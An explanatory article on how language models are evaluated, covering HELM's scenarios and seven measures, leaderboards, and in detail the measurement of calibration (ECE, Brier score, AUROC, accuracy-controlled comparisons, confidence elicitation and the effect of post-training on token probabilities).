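# Calibration, robustness, fairness and toxicity in language model evaluation, and the trade-offs between them

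## What is measured when a language model is evaluated

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text, called the completion, one small piece at a time. Developers, researchers and customers compare models by giving them a fixed set of test questions, called a benchmark, and scoring the completions. The usual score is accuracy, which is the task's standard measure of correctness averaged over its questions. Accuracy shows how often a model is right, but people who rely on a model also need some sign of when an answer may be wrong, and answers that stay correct when the prompt contains a typing error. They also need a model that works equally well for different groups of people, does not produce abusive text, and costs an acceptable amount to run. Evaluation researchers have developed numerical measures for each of these needs, with varying success.

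### From prompt to score

The running example in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) is an anatomy question from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. The question is which term describes "the body's ability to maintain its normal state". The options are anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and the correct answer, homeostasis.

The model receives this question at the end of a longer prompt. The prompt starts with a line introducing multiple-choice questions about anatomy. Five solved questions follow, each ending with the letter of the right answer. The test question is last, with its options lettered A to D. The prompt ends with the word "Answer:", and the model has to continue it. The testers set the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words, to zero, so that the model returns its most likely continuation.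 They also limit the completion to one token, the unit in which a model reads and writes. A token can be a short word, part of a word or, as here, a single letter.

Before it produces a token, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. These are its token probabilities. For the anatomy question it might give 0.62 to D, 0.21 to A and the remainder to everything else. It then returns D, and a tester can read the 0.62 as the model's confidence, meaning the probability, from 0 to 1, that it attaches to its own answer being right. A longer answer needs one more step. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed in the light of the tokens before it:

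p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a product of about 0.35, so long answers look doubtful merely because they are long. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes the common remedy of taking the *T*-th root of the product for an answer of *T* tokens, which brings the figure in this example back to 0.9. Software usually reports the logarithms of these probabilities, or "logprobs", because adding logarithms is easier than multiplying many small numbers.

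A program compares the letter with the reference answer and records 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The mean of these scores across all questions is the accuracy. Liang and colleagues capped each test at 1,000 questions and ran it three times with different solved examples in the prompt, because the choice of examples can shift the result.

They also give illustrative scores for the anatomy test. The model's accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly, is 0.571, and a conventional benchmark would report only this score. The calibration error is 0.221, which means the model's confidence differs from its accuracy by about 22 percentage points on average. Accuracy falls to 0.551 when the questions contain small corruptions such as misspellings, and to 0.524 when the dialect or the people mentioned are changed.

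### What the average leaves out

Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first gives every answer a confidence of 0.99, while the second gives 0.99 to its right answers and 0.3 to its wrong ones. A clinic using the second model could send only the 100 low-confidence answers to a doctor, but a clinic using the first would have to check all 1,000 or none. Both models score 90%, yet, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense put it, they "are not interchangeable". Higher accuracy also doesn't reliably come with better calibration. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 models on 200 questions, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

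The same 90% may also be fragile. A benchmark normally puts each question in only one wording, so a model that would lose 150 of its 900 right answers if the questions contained a few typing errors gets the same score as a model that would lose none.

Average accuracy also hides how errors are distributed among groups of people. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 questions come from speakers of a minority dialect, and 60 of the 100 wrong answers are to those questions. The model is then right 40% of the time for these speakers and about 96% of the time for everyone else, but the published figure is still 90%. Liang and colleagues warn of this when they define accuracy. The score also omits some qualities entirely, since a test that asks for a single letter doesn't measure whether the model writes insults when asked for a paragraph.

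### The design of HELM

In 2022, Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models tried to measure all these qualities in one benchmark, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), which tested 30 models from 12 organisations. Before HELM, models had public results on an average of 17.9% of its core scenarios. The original papers for two prominent models, Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model, had no test datasets in common. HELM raised the coverage to 96.0%, which took 4,939 runs, about $38,000 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 GPU hours for open ones.

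Each run in HELM combines a scenario, an adaptation method and a metric. A scenario is a task with its test questions and reference answers. HELM describes scenarios by task, language and domain, where domain means the kind of text, who wrote it and when, and it gives priority to tasks that ordinary users would meet. The 16 core scenarios are all in English. Nine are question answering, on material that ranges from film scripts to web searches. Two involve ranking passages for a search query, and two involve summarising news articles. The remaining three are judging whether a film review is positive, detecting toxic comments, and a set of 11 varied classification tasks, such as sorting bank customers' queries.

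Adaptation is whatever turns a general model into a system that performs the task. It can mean further training on examples of the task, but HELM used only prompting, with the same five solved examples for every model. The way a model is prompted can greatly affect its score. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which the model picks the right ending to a short passage, Meta's OPT model scored 79.1% when each ending came in a separate prompt without solved examples. It scored 30.2%, close to chance, when all the endings appeared together in one exam-style prompt with five examples. An accuracy figure therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model. Standardising the prompt makes the comparison orderly but, as the HELM team acknowledged, not necessarily fair to each model.

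Solved examples mattered more in 2022 because most of the models had been through only one stage of training. In that stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting model is good at continuing text but not especially good at doing what someone asks. Post-training is all the training that follows. Developers show the model examples of instructions carried out well, and they use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score reflects people's preferences between answers. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai pretrained its recent model GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens and then post-trained it with reinforcement learning, according to the news report *GLM-5 Scales Up*.

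Post-training affects how models are prompted in evaluations and can change what their token probabilities mean. Models that follow instructions can be tested without solved examples, and testers such as Artificial Analysis now give them only instructions. After pretraining, token probabilities reflect how often one piece of text follows another. After post-training, they also reflect what earned a reward. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) caution in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that these probabilities may not be reliable estimates of whether an answer is correct.

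### How HELM chose its seven measures

The metric turns completions and probabilities into a number. To decide which qualities to measure, Liang and colleagues went through the calls for papers and subject lists of the main AI conferences and listed every quality that researchers there study. This produced 32 candidates, from accuracy and privacy to creativity and emotional intelligence. They then kept those that a tester could measure without knowing how the developer built the model, seeing its internal workings, or knowing anything about the product or social setting around it.

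Seven qualities passed. Interpretability failed because it requires looking inside the model, privacy because it requires knowing how the developer made the model, and security because it depends on the wider system. Trustworthiness and user experience failed because they depend on the people involved. The seven are therefore the qualities that a tester could measure on any model in 2022, not necessarily the seven that matter most. As an exception, the team included the energy used and carbon emitted in training under efficiency, using developers' published figures or estimates where enough information existed.

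| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the model right? |
| Calibration | Does the model's confidence match how often it is right? |
| Robustness | Does the model stay right when the wording changes slightly? |
| Fairness | Is the model equally accurate for different groups and dialects? |
| Social bias | Does the model's text represent some groups less, or in stereotyped roles? |
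| Toxicity | How often does the model produce abusive, hateful or threatening text? |
| Efficiency | How much time, energy and carbon do training and use take? |

HELM defined a language model as a box that returns a completion together with its log probabilities, and its calibration scores depend on those probabilities. Testers can no longer count on getting them. Even in 2022, the HELM team could not get probabilities from five of the 30 models. AI21 Labs' models returned incorrect ones at temperature zero, so HELM reports no calibration results for them either. Since then, some large providers have withdrawn log probabilities for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Microsoft lists logprobs among the unsupported settings for the reasoning models it hosts, and a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reproduces the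 error message that GPT-5 series models return when a user requests them. Testers have to get such models' confidence in another way, for instance by asking the model to state it.

### The grid of scenarios and measures

Earlier benchmarks mostly used one main measure for each scenario, usually accuracy, and left other qualities to separate datasets. A researcher interested in toxicity would test a model on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings meant to draw out toxic continuations, and report the result separately. In *Language Models are Changing AI*, the post that launched HELM, Bommasani, Liang and Lee object that this separates a quality from the setting in which people will use the model. A low toxicity score on sentence openings does not show how the model behaves when it answers questions about a film script, and researchers cannot see a trade-off between accuracy and toxicity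 unless they measure both on the same task.

HELM therefore crosses its 16 core scenarios with its seven measures, which makes 112 cells, and fills 98 of them, or 87.5%. Of the 14 empty cells, eight are the bias and toxicity cells of four multiple-choice scenarios, among them MMLU. In these scenarios the model only chooses among fixed options, so it writes no text to check for slurs or stereotypes. The other six are the calibration, robustness and fairness cells of the two summarisation scenarios, which the team left empty because they doubted that the numbers would be valid. If a tester alters a news article, the ideal summary may change too, and no general rule gives the new one. Calibration is hard to measure in long text for a related reason. An article can have many good summaries, so there is no single right answer whose probability a tester could check.

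Some scores in HELM's grid of scenarios and metrics can carry little information. HELM reports toxicity for the film-review scenario, where the expected completion is "Positive" or "Negative", and for a set of yes-or-no questions, so low toxicity there is hardly informative. The robustness column covers both small changes that should leave the answer the same and edits that should reverse it, but suitable edits of the second kind existed for only two of the 16 scenarios. HELM also supplements the grid with the older sort of test, adding 26 scenarios for particular skills and risks, including RealToxicityPrompts.

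Each model's result is a table of scores, which Liang and colleagues declined to reduce to one overall number. They argue that in almost every pair of models, each does better on some scores, so calling one better overall requires a judgement about which uses and qualities matter more.

### Leaderboards and model reports

Most readers encounter evaluation through leaderboards, public tables that rank models by score and add new models as they appear. A prominent example in late 2026 is the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations into one score, with a quarter of the weight each for office-type knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. Nearly all of that weight goes to successful or high-quality work. The hallucination rate, which reflects how often a model answers wrongly when it could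 have declined, counts for 5%. Calibration, fairness and toxicity have no separate components.

Even a single capability score can combine widely different results. Sebastian Raschka's gallery of these results lists Mistral Large 4 with a total of 26.0, but its category scores are 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general questions, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. The total doesn't show that the model would perform quite differently on office documents than on physics.

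The reports that developers publish with their models also tend to omit calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense examined nine recent reports, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found results on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks but none on calibration. They present this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. A wider survey by Hu and colleagues in November 2026 also found no calibration results for the major releases they examined after GPT-4, whose report was the last to include calibration curves. Some of the later reports include tests of factual accuracy, but none compares a model's confidence with how often it is right.

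## How calibration is measured

A model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are correct, and the same holds at every other level of confidence. Because a single answer is either right or wrong, testers need many answers to measure calibration, and a rule for turning the differences between confidence and results into one number. The two most common rules are the expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score.

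Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at a confidence of 0.9, and 48 of them are right. It gives the other 40 at a confidence of 0.6, and 22 of them are right. Its accuracy is therefore 70%.

### Expected calibration error

To compute ECE, a tester sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, called bins. Within each bin, the tester subtracts the average confidence from the accuracy and ignores the sign of the result. ECE is the average of these gaps, with each bin counting in proportion to the number of answers in it:

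ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, and acc_b and conf_b are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. In the example, the answers at 0.9 confidence have an accuracy of 48/60 = 0.8, a gap of 0.1. The answers at 0.6 confidence have an accuracy of 22/40 = 0.55, a gap of 0.05.

ECE = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08

The model's confidence is off by 8 percentage points on average. It is too high in both bins, so the model is overconfident, but the expected calibration error (ECE) would be the same if the confidence were too low by the same amounts. Researchers often add a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence for each bin, to show the direction of the error.

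### The Brier score

The Brier score works without bins. It takes the confidence c of each answer, subtracts the outcome z (1 for right, 0 for wrong), squares the difference and averages the squares:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (c_i − z_i)²

A right answer given with 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6 confidence, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The sum for the example is 48 × 0.01 + 12 × 0.81 + 22 × 0.16 + 18 × 0.36 = 20.2. Dividing by the 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.202. Almost half of it comes from the 12 wrong answers given with 0.9 confidence.

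*ConfidenceBench* uses the Brier score because it is a proper scoring rule: a model gets its best expected score by reporting its actual estimate of the probability that an answer is right. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports c, the expected score is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which is lowest (best) when c equals p. ECE lacks this property, since a model can bring it to zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

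When all the answers in a group share the same confidence, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy, so a lower value is better, despite the name. In the example it is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.007. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy of 0.7, which is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.15² = 0.015. A high value means the confidence levels separate stronger answers from weaker ones. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy a and equals a(1 − a), here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.007 − 0.015 + 0.21 = 0.202.

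Uncertainty is by far the largest of the three, so Brier scores are hard to interpret without also knowing the accuracy. In *ConfidenceBench*, a model that guesses at random among four options and reports 25% confidence has an expected score of 0.1875. That is better than the 0.202 of the model in the example, which is right 70% of the time. The guessing model scores well because its low confidence matches its low accuracy.

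### Using confidence to choose answers

Unlike the model in the example, which uses two levels of confidence, a constant model might assign a confidence of 0.7 to every answer and be right 70% of the time. Its ECE is 0 because its confidence matches its accuracy exactly, but that confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust because it is the same for all of them. Its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

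Selective classification measures this kind of usefulness. The model answers only the questions on which it is most confident, and coverage is the share of questions it answers. At 60% coverage, the two-level model keeps the 60 answers it gave with 0.9 confidence and is right on 80% of them. The constant model has to pick its 60 answers arbitrarily, so its expected accuracy stays at 70%.

Repeating this at every level of coverage gives a coverage-accuracy curve. The two-level model's curve is flat at 80% up to 60% coverage. It then falls as answers with 0.6 confidence are included, to about 74% at 80% coverage and 70% at full coverage. The area under the curve, which is the average accuracy over all levels of coverage, is 0.78 for the two-level model and 0.70 for the constant one. A model that ranked the same 70 right answers above all the wrong ones would reach 0.95. HELM reports this area,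 along with the accuracy at 10% coverage.

Another common measure of confidence ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. A score of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The two-level model has 70 right and 30 wrong answers, which make 2,100 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 864 pairs, and the two are tied in 972. Its AUROC is therefore (864 + 486) / 2,100 = 0.64.

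| | Two-level model | Constant model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.08 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.202 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy at 60% coverage | 80% | 70% |
| AUROC | 0.64 | 0.50 |

Real models can be very poorly calibrated and still produce a useful ranking. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The model's average confidence on the remaining 87 was 0.617, but it solved only nine, or 10%. Its ECE was 0.513 and its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving a confidence of 0.5 every time.

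The model's AUROC was still 0.714. It solved four of the 17 problems it had given a confidence of 0.75 or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could use its confidence scores to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model would solve. The AUROC is a rough estimate because the model solved only nine problems and some of the problems had similar proofs.

Calibration is also much easier to fix than the ranking of answers by confidence. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) tested seven models on AfriMMLU, a set of MMLU questions professionally translated into 16 African languages. For each model and language, Grimbly used Platt scaling, which fits a rising curve that converts the original confidence into a better-calibrated one. ECE in the African languages fell from 0.43 to about 0.05. A rising curve keeps the answers in the same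 order, so Platt scaling can't change AUROC or the coverage-accuracy curve.

Grimbly measures the practical effect as the share of questions a model can answer, most confident first, before its error rate exceeds its error rate in English. In the African languages this share was about 7.6%, and recalibration didn't raise it, although the recalibrated ECE alone would make the problem look solved. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have raised the share to about 51%.

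### The effect of bins and sample size

ECE also depends on how the tester draws the bins, because errors in opposite directions cancel when they fall into the same bin. Suppose that in the example 30 of the 40 answers at 0.6 were right instead of 22. The model would then be overconfident by 0.1 at the higher level and underconfident by 0.15 at the lower one, and its ECE with two bins would be 0.12. If the tester put all 100 answers into a single bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.78, so ECE would be 0.

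There is no agreed number of bins. HELM uses ten equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of answers. Grimbly uses 15 equal-mass bins, and Khaitan and colleagues use five ranges of confidence between 0.5 and 1. *MSQA* (2026), a multilingual test of factual questions from different cultures, uses ten bins of equal width between 0 and 1.

Equal-width bins work badly when most answers have nearly the same confidence, as they often do. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), a Qwen model had more than 0.99 confidence in its answers to 68.9% of the English questions, and 65.6% of those answers were right. Ten equal-width bins would put all of them in the top bin, leaving less than a third of the answers for the other nine. Equal-mass bins divide the crowded part of the scale more finely, but where answers are sparse, a single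 bin may cover a wide range of confidence.

*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) describes choosing the number of bins as a trade-off between bias and variance, because wide bins can average away real errors and small bins contain too few answers to estimate accuracy reliably. ECE ignores the sign of each bin's gap between confidence and accuracy, so gaps that arise by chance add up instead of cancelling.

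Chance alone can give a perfectly calibrated model a large ECE. If the model's confidence is always close to 0.7 and it is tested on 100 questions, its ECE averages about 0.04 with one bin, about 0.11 with ten bins of ten answers, and 0.42 with 100 bins of one answer. With 1,000 questions, HELM's limit for each test, the average with ten bins is still about 0.04. A difference of a few hundredths between two models on one scenario may therefore be due to chance.

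In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) built simulated tasks, such as predicting whether a company will default on its debts, in which they knew the exact probability of every outcome. When they measured calibration within subgroups of cases, even the true probabilities received an error above zero.

### Comparing models with different accuracy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that a lower ECE often doesn't show that one model judges its own answers better than another, even when the test is large enough and the bins are sensible. Their reason is that ECE and the Brier score both depend on accuracy.

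If a model gives every answer the same confidence q, all its answers fall into one bin, and its expected calibration error (ECE) is |q − a|, where a is its accuracy. Two models that always say 0.9, with accuracies of 80% and 50%, have ECEs of 0.1 and 0.4 and Brier scores of 0.17 and 0.41. The more accurate model looks much better calibrated, although both give the same confidence every time, which doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) makes a similar point about easy tests, where a model that always says 0.99 and is right 97% of the time has an ECE of only 0.02.

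The argument extends to models whose confidence varies. Suppose two models have the same spread of confidence over their right answers, with an average of μ₁, and the same spread over their wrong answers, with an average of μ₀. If both are overconfident in every bin, Yang and colleagues show that their ECEs differ by:

difference in accuracy × (1 − μ₁ + μ₀)

With averages of 0.95 for right answers and 0.8 for wrong ones, a lead of 20 points in accuracy lowers ECE by 0.17.

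One study compared eight pairs of open-weight models. Three pairs set a small model against a large one from the same family (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS). The other five set a model that reasons at length before answering against the same model with less or no reasoning. The questions came from FreshQA and TriviaQA, which test factual knowledge, and from GPQA Diamond, LiveBench and MMLU-Pro, which test reasoning and academic problem solving. The researchers measured confidence in three ways, including asking the model to state it.

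Across the 40 combinations of model pair and dataset, differences in accuracy and ECE had a correlation of −0.67 (95% interval −0.81 to −0.45), so models with a larger lead in accuracy tended to have a larger apparent lead in calibration. This is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it, since a stronger model might also be better at estimating whether its answers are correct. Yang and colleagues therefore propose accuracy-controlled evaluation (ACE), which repeats the comparison in three ways.

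The instance-aligned comparison keeps only the questions that both models answer correctly or both answer wrongly. The models have equal accuracy on these questions, so any difference in ECE comes from their confidence. The drawback is that the comparison drops the questions that only one model answers correctly. In the experiments, it kept a median of 78% of the questions and never less than 55%.

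The distribution-aligned comparison keeps every question but reweights the stronger model's answers so that its accuracy matches the weaker model's. If the stronger model's accuracy is a_A and the weaker model's is a_B, each of the stronger model's right answers gets a weight of a_B / a_A and each wrong answer a weight of (1 − a_B) / (1 − a_A). With accuracies of 80% and 50%, a right answer counts 0.625 times and a wrong one 2.5 times. The tester then computes ECE or the Brier score from the weighted answers.

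The candidate-aligned comparison pools both models' answers to each question, and each model states how likely every answer in the pool is to be correct. Because the models judge the same answers, differences in what they wrote don't affect the comparison. The method can also show whether a model favours its own answers. But judging a given answer is a different task from answering a question and then reporting confidence.

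The results for two Qwen2.5 models on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, show how much the choice can matter. Both models stated their confidence in words. The smaller model answered 41.4% of the questions correctly and the larger one 71.7%.

| Comparison | ECE, Qwen2.5-7B | ECE, Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Instance-aligned | 0.270 | 0.276 |
| Distribution-aligned | 0.328 | 0.400 |
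| Candidate-aligned | 0.284 | 0.186 |

By raw scores, the large model is clearly better calibrated than the small one. The two are equally well calibrated on the questions where they had the same result, but the large model is worse after reweighting and better when both judge the same answers. In other cases, the larger model's advantage remained under every control. On MMLU-Pro, for example, the larger Llama 3.1 model had a raw ECE of 0.285, against 0.573 for the smaller one, and it remained much better calibrated in all three comparisons.

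Yang and colleagues made 720 comparisons across all model pairs, datasets, measures and ways of obtaining confidence. In 265 of them (37%), the model with the better raw score had the worse score after the control. The rate of these reversals ranged from 0% to 65% depending on the setting, and was much higher when the two models' accuracies differed by more than 0.1. When the researchers redrew the questions at random 2,000 times, only 122 of the 265 reversals held in at least 95% of the draws. The comparisons also reuse the same models and questions, so the 720 results are far from independent.

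A more basic problem with reweighting is that it assumes the stronger model's confidence on right answers and on wrong answers would stay the same if the model were less accurate. A well-calibrated model would instead become less confident as the questions became harder. For example, a model that gives 60 answers at 0.9 confidence, with 54 right, and 40 at 0.6, with 24 right, is perfectly calibrated, with an accuracy of 78% and an ECE of 0. Reweighting its answers to an accuracy of 50% raises its ECE to about 0.24, because the wrong answers count for more while their confidence stays the same. Some reversals may therefore come from the reweighting and not from poor calibration in the stronger model.

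Which score to use depends on its purpose. Someone who has already chosen a model and wants to know whether answers it gives with "90%" confidence are right about 90% of the time needs the raw ECE on questions like their own. Yang and colleagues accept that raw scores are meaningful for this purpose, but object to using them as evidence that one model is better than another at recognising its mistakes. The constant-confidence example makes that objection hard to rebut. Their experiments do not establish how far the pattern extends to closed commercial models, or whether the controlled rankings predict which model is better at deciding when to abstain.

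Accuracy doesn't explain every difference in ECE. On *MSQA*, Gemini-3.1-Pro was the strongest model overall but had a higher ECE than GPT-5.2 (0.391 versus 0.341). The paper calls GPT-5.2's calibration reasonable, which is generous for an average gap of 34 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

Controlling for accuracy can also hide a real problem. In Grimbly's study, the average AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. The gap did not change when correct English answers were removed at random until the accuracies matched, since AUROC does not depend on the proportion of right answers. It closed almost completely when the accuracies were matched by keeping only the hardest English questions, because the models' confidence is also a poor guide to correctness on those questions. Their confidence in the African languages was no more reliable than before.

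ECE was 0.19 higher in the African languages than in English on the full set of questions, but 0.09 lower when the comparison was with the hardest English questions. When Grimbly then compared questions of equal difficulty in English, between 54% and 91% of the AUROC gap remained. The models were still less accurate in the African languages at almost every level of difficulty, so he could not tell whether their confidence was weaker there or the questions were harder for them. He recommends publishing the raw and adjusted gaps together, with a description of the questions used for the adjustment.

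### Errors that cancel

A model can have a low ECE on a large test and still be badly calibrated on most of the questions. Suppose it gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right on 90% of the history questions and 50% of the law questions. If the test has equal numbers of both, the model's overall accuracy is 70% and its ECE is 0, but it is underconfident by 20 points in history and overconfident by 20 points in law. Finer bins don't help, because all the answers have the same confidence and fall in the same bin.

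A tester who knows the relevant groups in advance, such as school subjects or social groups, can compute ECE for each one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, look for groups that nobody has defined beforehand. For each question, they subtract the model's confidence from the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A right answer at 0.7 confidence gives +0.3 and a wrong one gives −0.7. A single difference is weak evidence of miscalibration, because even a perfectly calibrated model produces both values. But if the average over many similar questions is well below zero, the model is overconfident on that kind of question.

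Deciding which questions are similar is the hard part. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar train a small neural network on the language model's internal representation of each question. The network learns to place questions so that the averages of neighbouring questions lie as far from zero as possible, which separates overconfident cases from underconfident ones. The network could also move the averages away from zero by isolating every question, but it would then be treating chance results as a pattern, so the training penalises neighbourhoods that are too small.

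The first test of the method used 10,000 artificial data points in three clusters, with confidence set too high in one cluster, too low in another and correct in the third. The overall reliability diagram looked nearly perfect because the errors cancelled out. The method recovered the pattern without using cluster labels, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors.

They then tested 12 base models, which have had no post-training, on four datasets. Three contained multiple-choice exam questions, and in the fourth the model had to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. For each of the 48 combinations, the method searched for a region of questions where the model was overconfident and a region where it was underconfident. The researchers measured calibration error on held-out questions, using a version of ECE that replaces bins with a smooth average.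 In 18 of the 48 combinations, the error in the worse region was at least 0.06 higher than on the whole test. On average, these regions contained 41% of the test questions.

Such a gap doesn't prove that opposite errors cancelled out, since one region may be more overconfident than the rest. In some cases, though, errors did occur in both directions. When Qwen3-8B compared chatbot replies, its overall reliability diagram suggested only moderate errors, but the method found large groups of cases with strong errors in opposite directions.

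Any search for bad regions will find some by luck. To estimate how much luck contributed, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shuffled the outcomes in the training data and repeated the whole search 20 times for six of the combinations. The gap fell to about zero in three of the six. For Qwen3-8B, it averaged 0.063 after shuffling, against 0.135 with the real data, so luck could account for about half of that gap. Retraining the network from different random starting points produced similar maps, with correlations from about 0.81 to 0.98.

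The maps can also be used to correct a model's confidence, by lowering it in overconfident regions and raising it in underconfident ones. Methods that use only the confidence score can't do this, because they must adjust any two answers with a confidence of 0.7 in the same way. These methods improved calibration on the whole test but often worsened it on questions where it had been good. The local correction reduced the error in both kinds of region without that side effect. It requires access to the model's internal representations and a large set of questions with known answers, from about 12,000 to 193,000 in these experiments. It also doesn't explain why a model is overconfident on one kind of question and underconfident on another. On MMLU-Pro, the regions mapped for Qwen3-8B did not match the exam subjects, so checking each subject separately would not have revealed them.

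## Where a model's confidence comes from and how training changes it

ECE and the Brier score both need a confidence for every answer. Testers can obtain it in several ways, and a model's calibration score can depend on which one they use. *CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) tested GPT-4o Mini on three tasks with fixed answer options. The model's average ECE was 0.21 using token probabilities and 0.12 using the confidence it stated itself.

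### Five ways to obtain confidence

**Token probability** is the probability that the model gave to its answer. Reading it as a measure of confidence works best when the answer is a single letter. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model may divide its probability among "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", so each looks less certain than it should. If the model reasons first, the probability is too high instead, because the model has usually given Canberra as the answer in its reasoning and the probability of writing the word again is close to 1. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), this method gave a reasoning model an ECE of 0.36, although it ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any other method in the comparison.

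**Stated confidence** is the percentage a model writes when prompted for both an answer and its confidence. A program then extracts the number from the reply. The model generates the percentage like any other text, and ordinary training does little to make it accurate. Many models give high percentages for almost every answer.

A tester can also measure confidence by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is true or false, and reading the probability of "True". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) calls this **P(True)**. The model judges the answer as a whole, so the probability isn't split among different wordings of the same answer. But a model that produced an answer from a false belief is likely to judge it true because of that same belief.

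**Agreement among samples.** The tester asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and counts how often the most common answer appears. If 12 of 15 replies are "Canberra", the confidence is 0.8. The method fails when a model repeats the same mistake. In Jawad and Caragea's tests of Qwen3 8B, agreement separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance on four datasets, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.53.

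**Grouping by meaning.** This extends the previous method to free text. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 replies to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, using a second language model where simple text matching was not enough. The confidence is the share of replies in the largest group. A wrong answer can still get high confidence if the model repeats it often, and the second model can group replies wrongly.

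| Method | Access needed | Extra cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Log probabilities | None |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens |
| Probability of "true" | Log probabilities | One more short query |
| Agreement among samples | Text only | Often 15 to 40 replies |
| Grouping by meaning | Text only, plus a second model | Up to 50 replies and the grouping |

### Why rewards distort probabilities

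Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also trained models to estimate, before answering, the probability that they knew the answer, but this worked less well on new kinds of task. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that calibration worsened after post-training, with ECE on part of MMLU rising from 0.007 to 0.074. Lower accuracy is unlikely to explain the increase, since the pretrained and post-trained versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tested.

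The two kinds of training reward different things. Suppose that, given everything a model has learned, answer A is right with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4. The model gives A a probability of π and B the rest. Pretraining penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually follows, so its average penalty is:

−0.6 ln π − 0.4 ln(1 − π)

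This is lowest when π is 0.6, so honest probabilities are the best strategy. Now suppose that training pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is:

0.6π + 0.4(1 − π) = 0.4 + 0.2π

This keeps rising until π reaches 1. The model would then always choose A, with full confidence, and be right 60% of the time. Rewards based on people's preferences similarly push the model towards whichever reply people rate more highly, whether or not it is correct. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, which limits the effect.

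Nakkiran and colleagues extend the first half of this argument to whole answers. They prove that a model's confidence in its largest group of answers is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment based on that confidence would lower the pretraining loss. For example, if answers with 70% confidence are right only 60% of the time, lowering their probability would reduce the loss. They conjecture that pretraining finds such adjustments when they are easy to learn. This requires the model to be able to estimate, before it starts writing, which answers it is likely to give.

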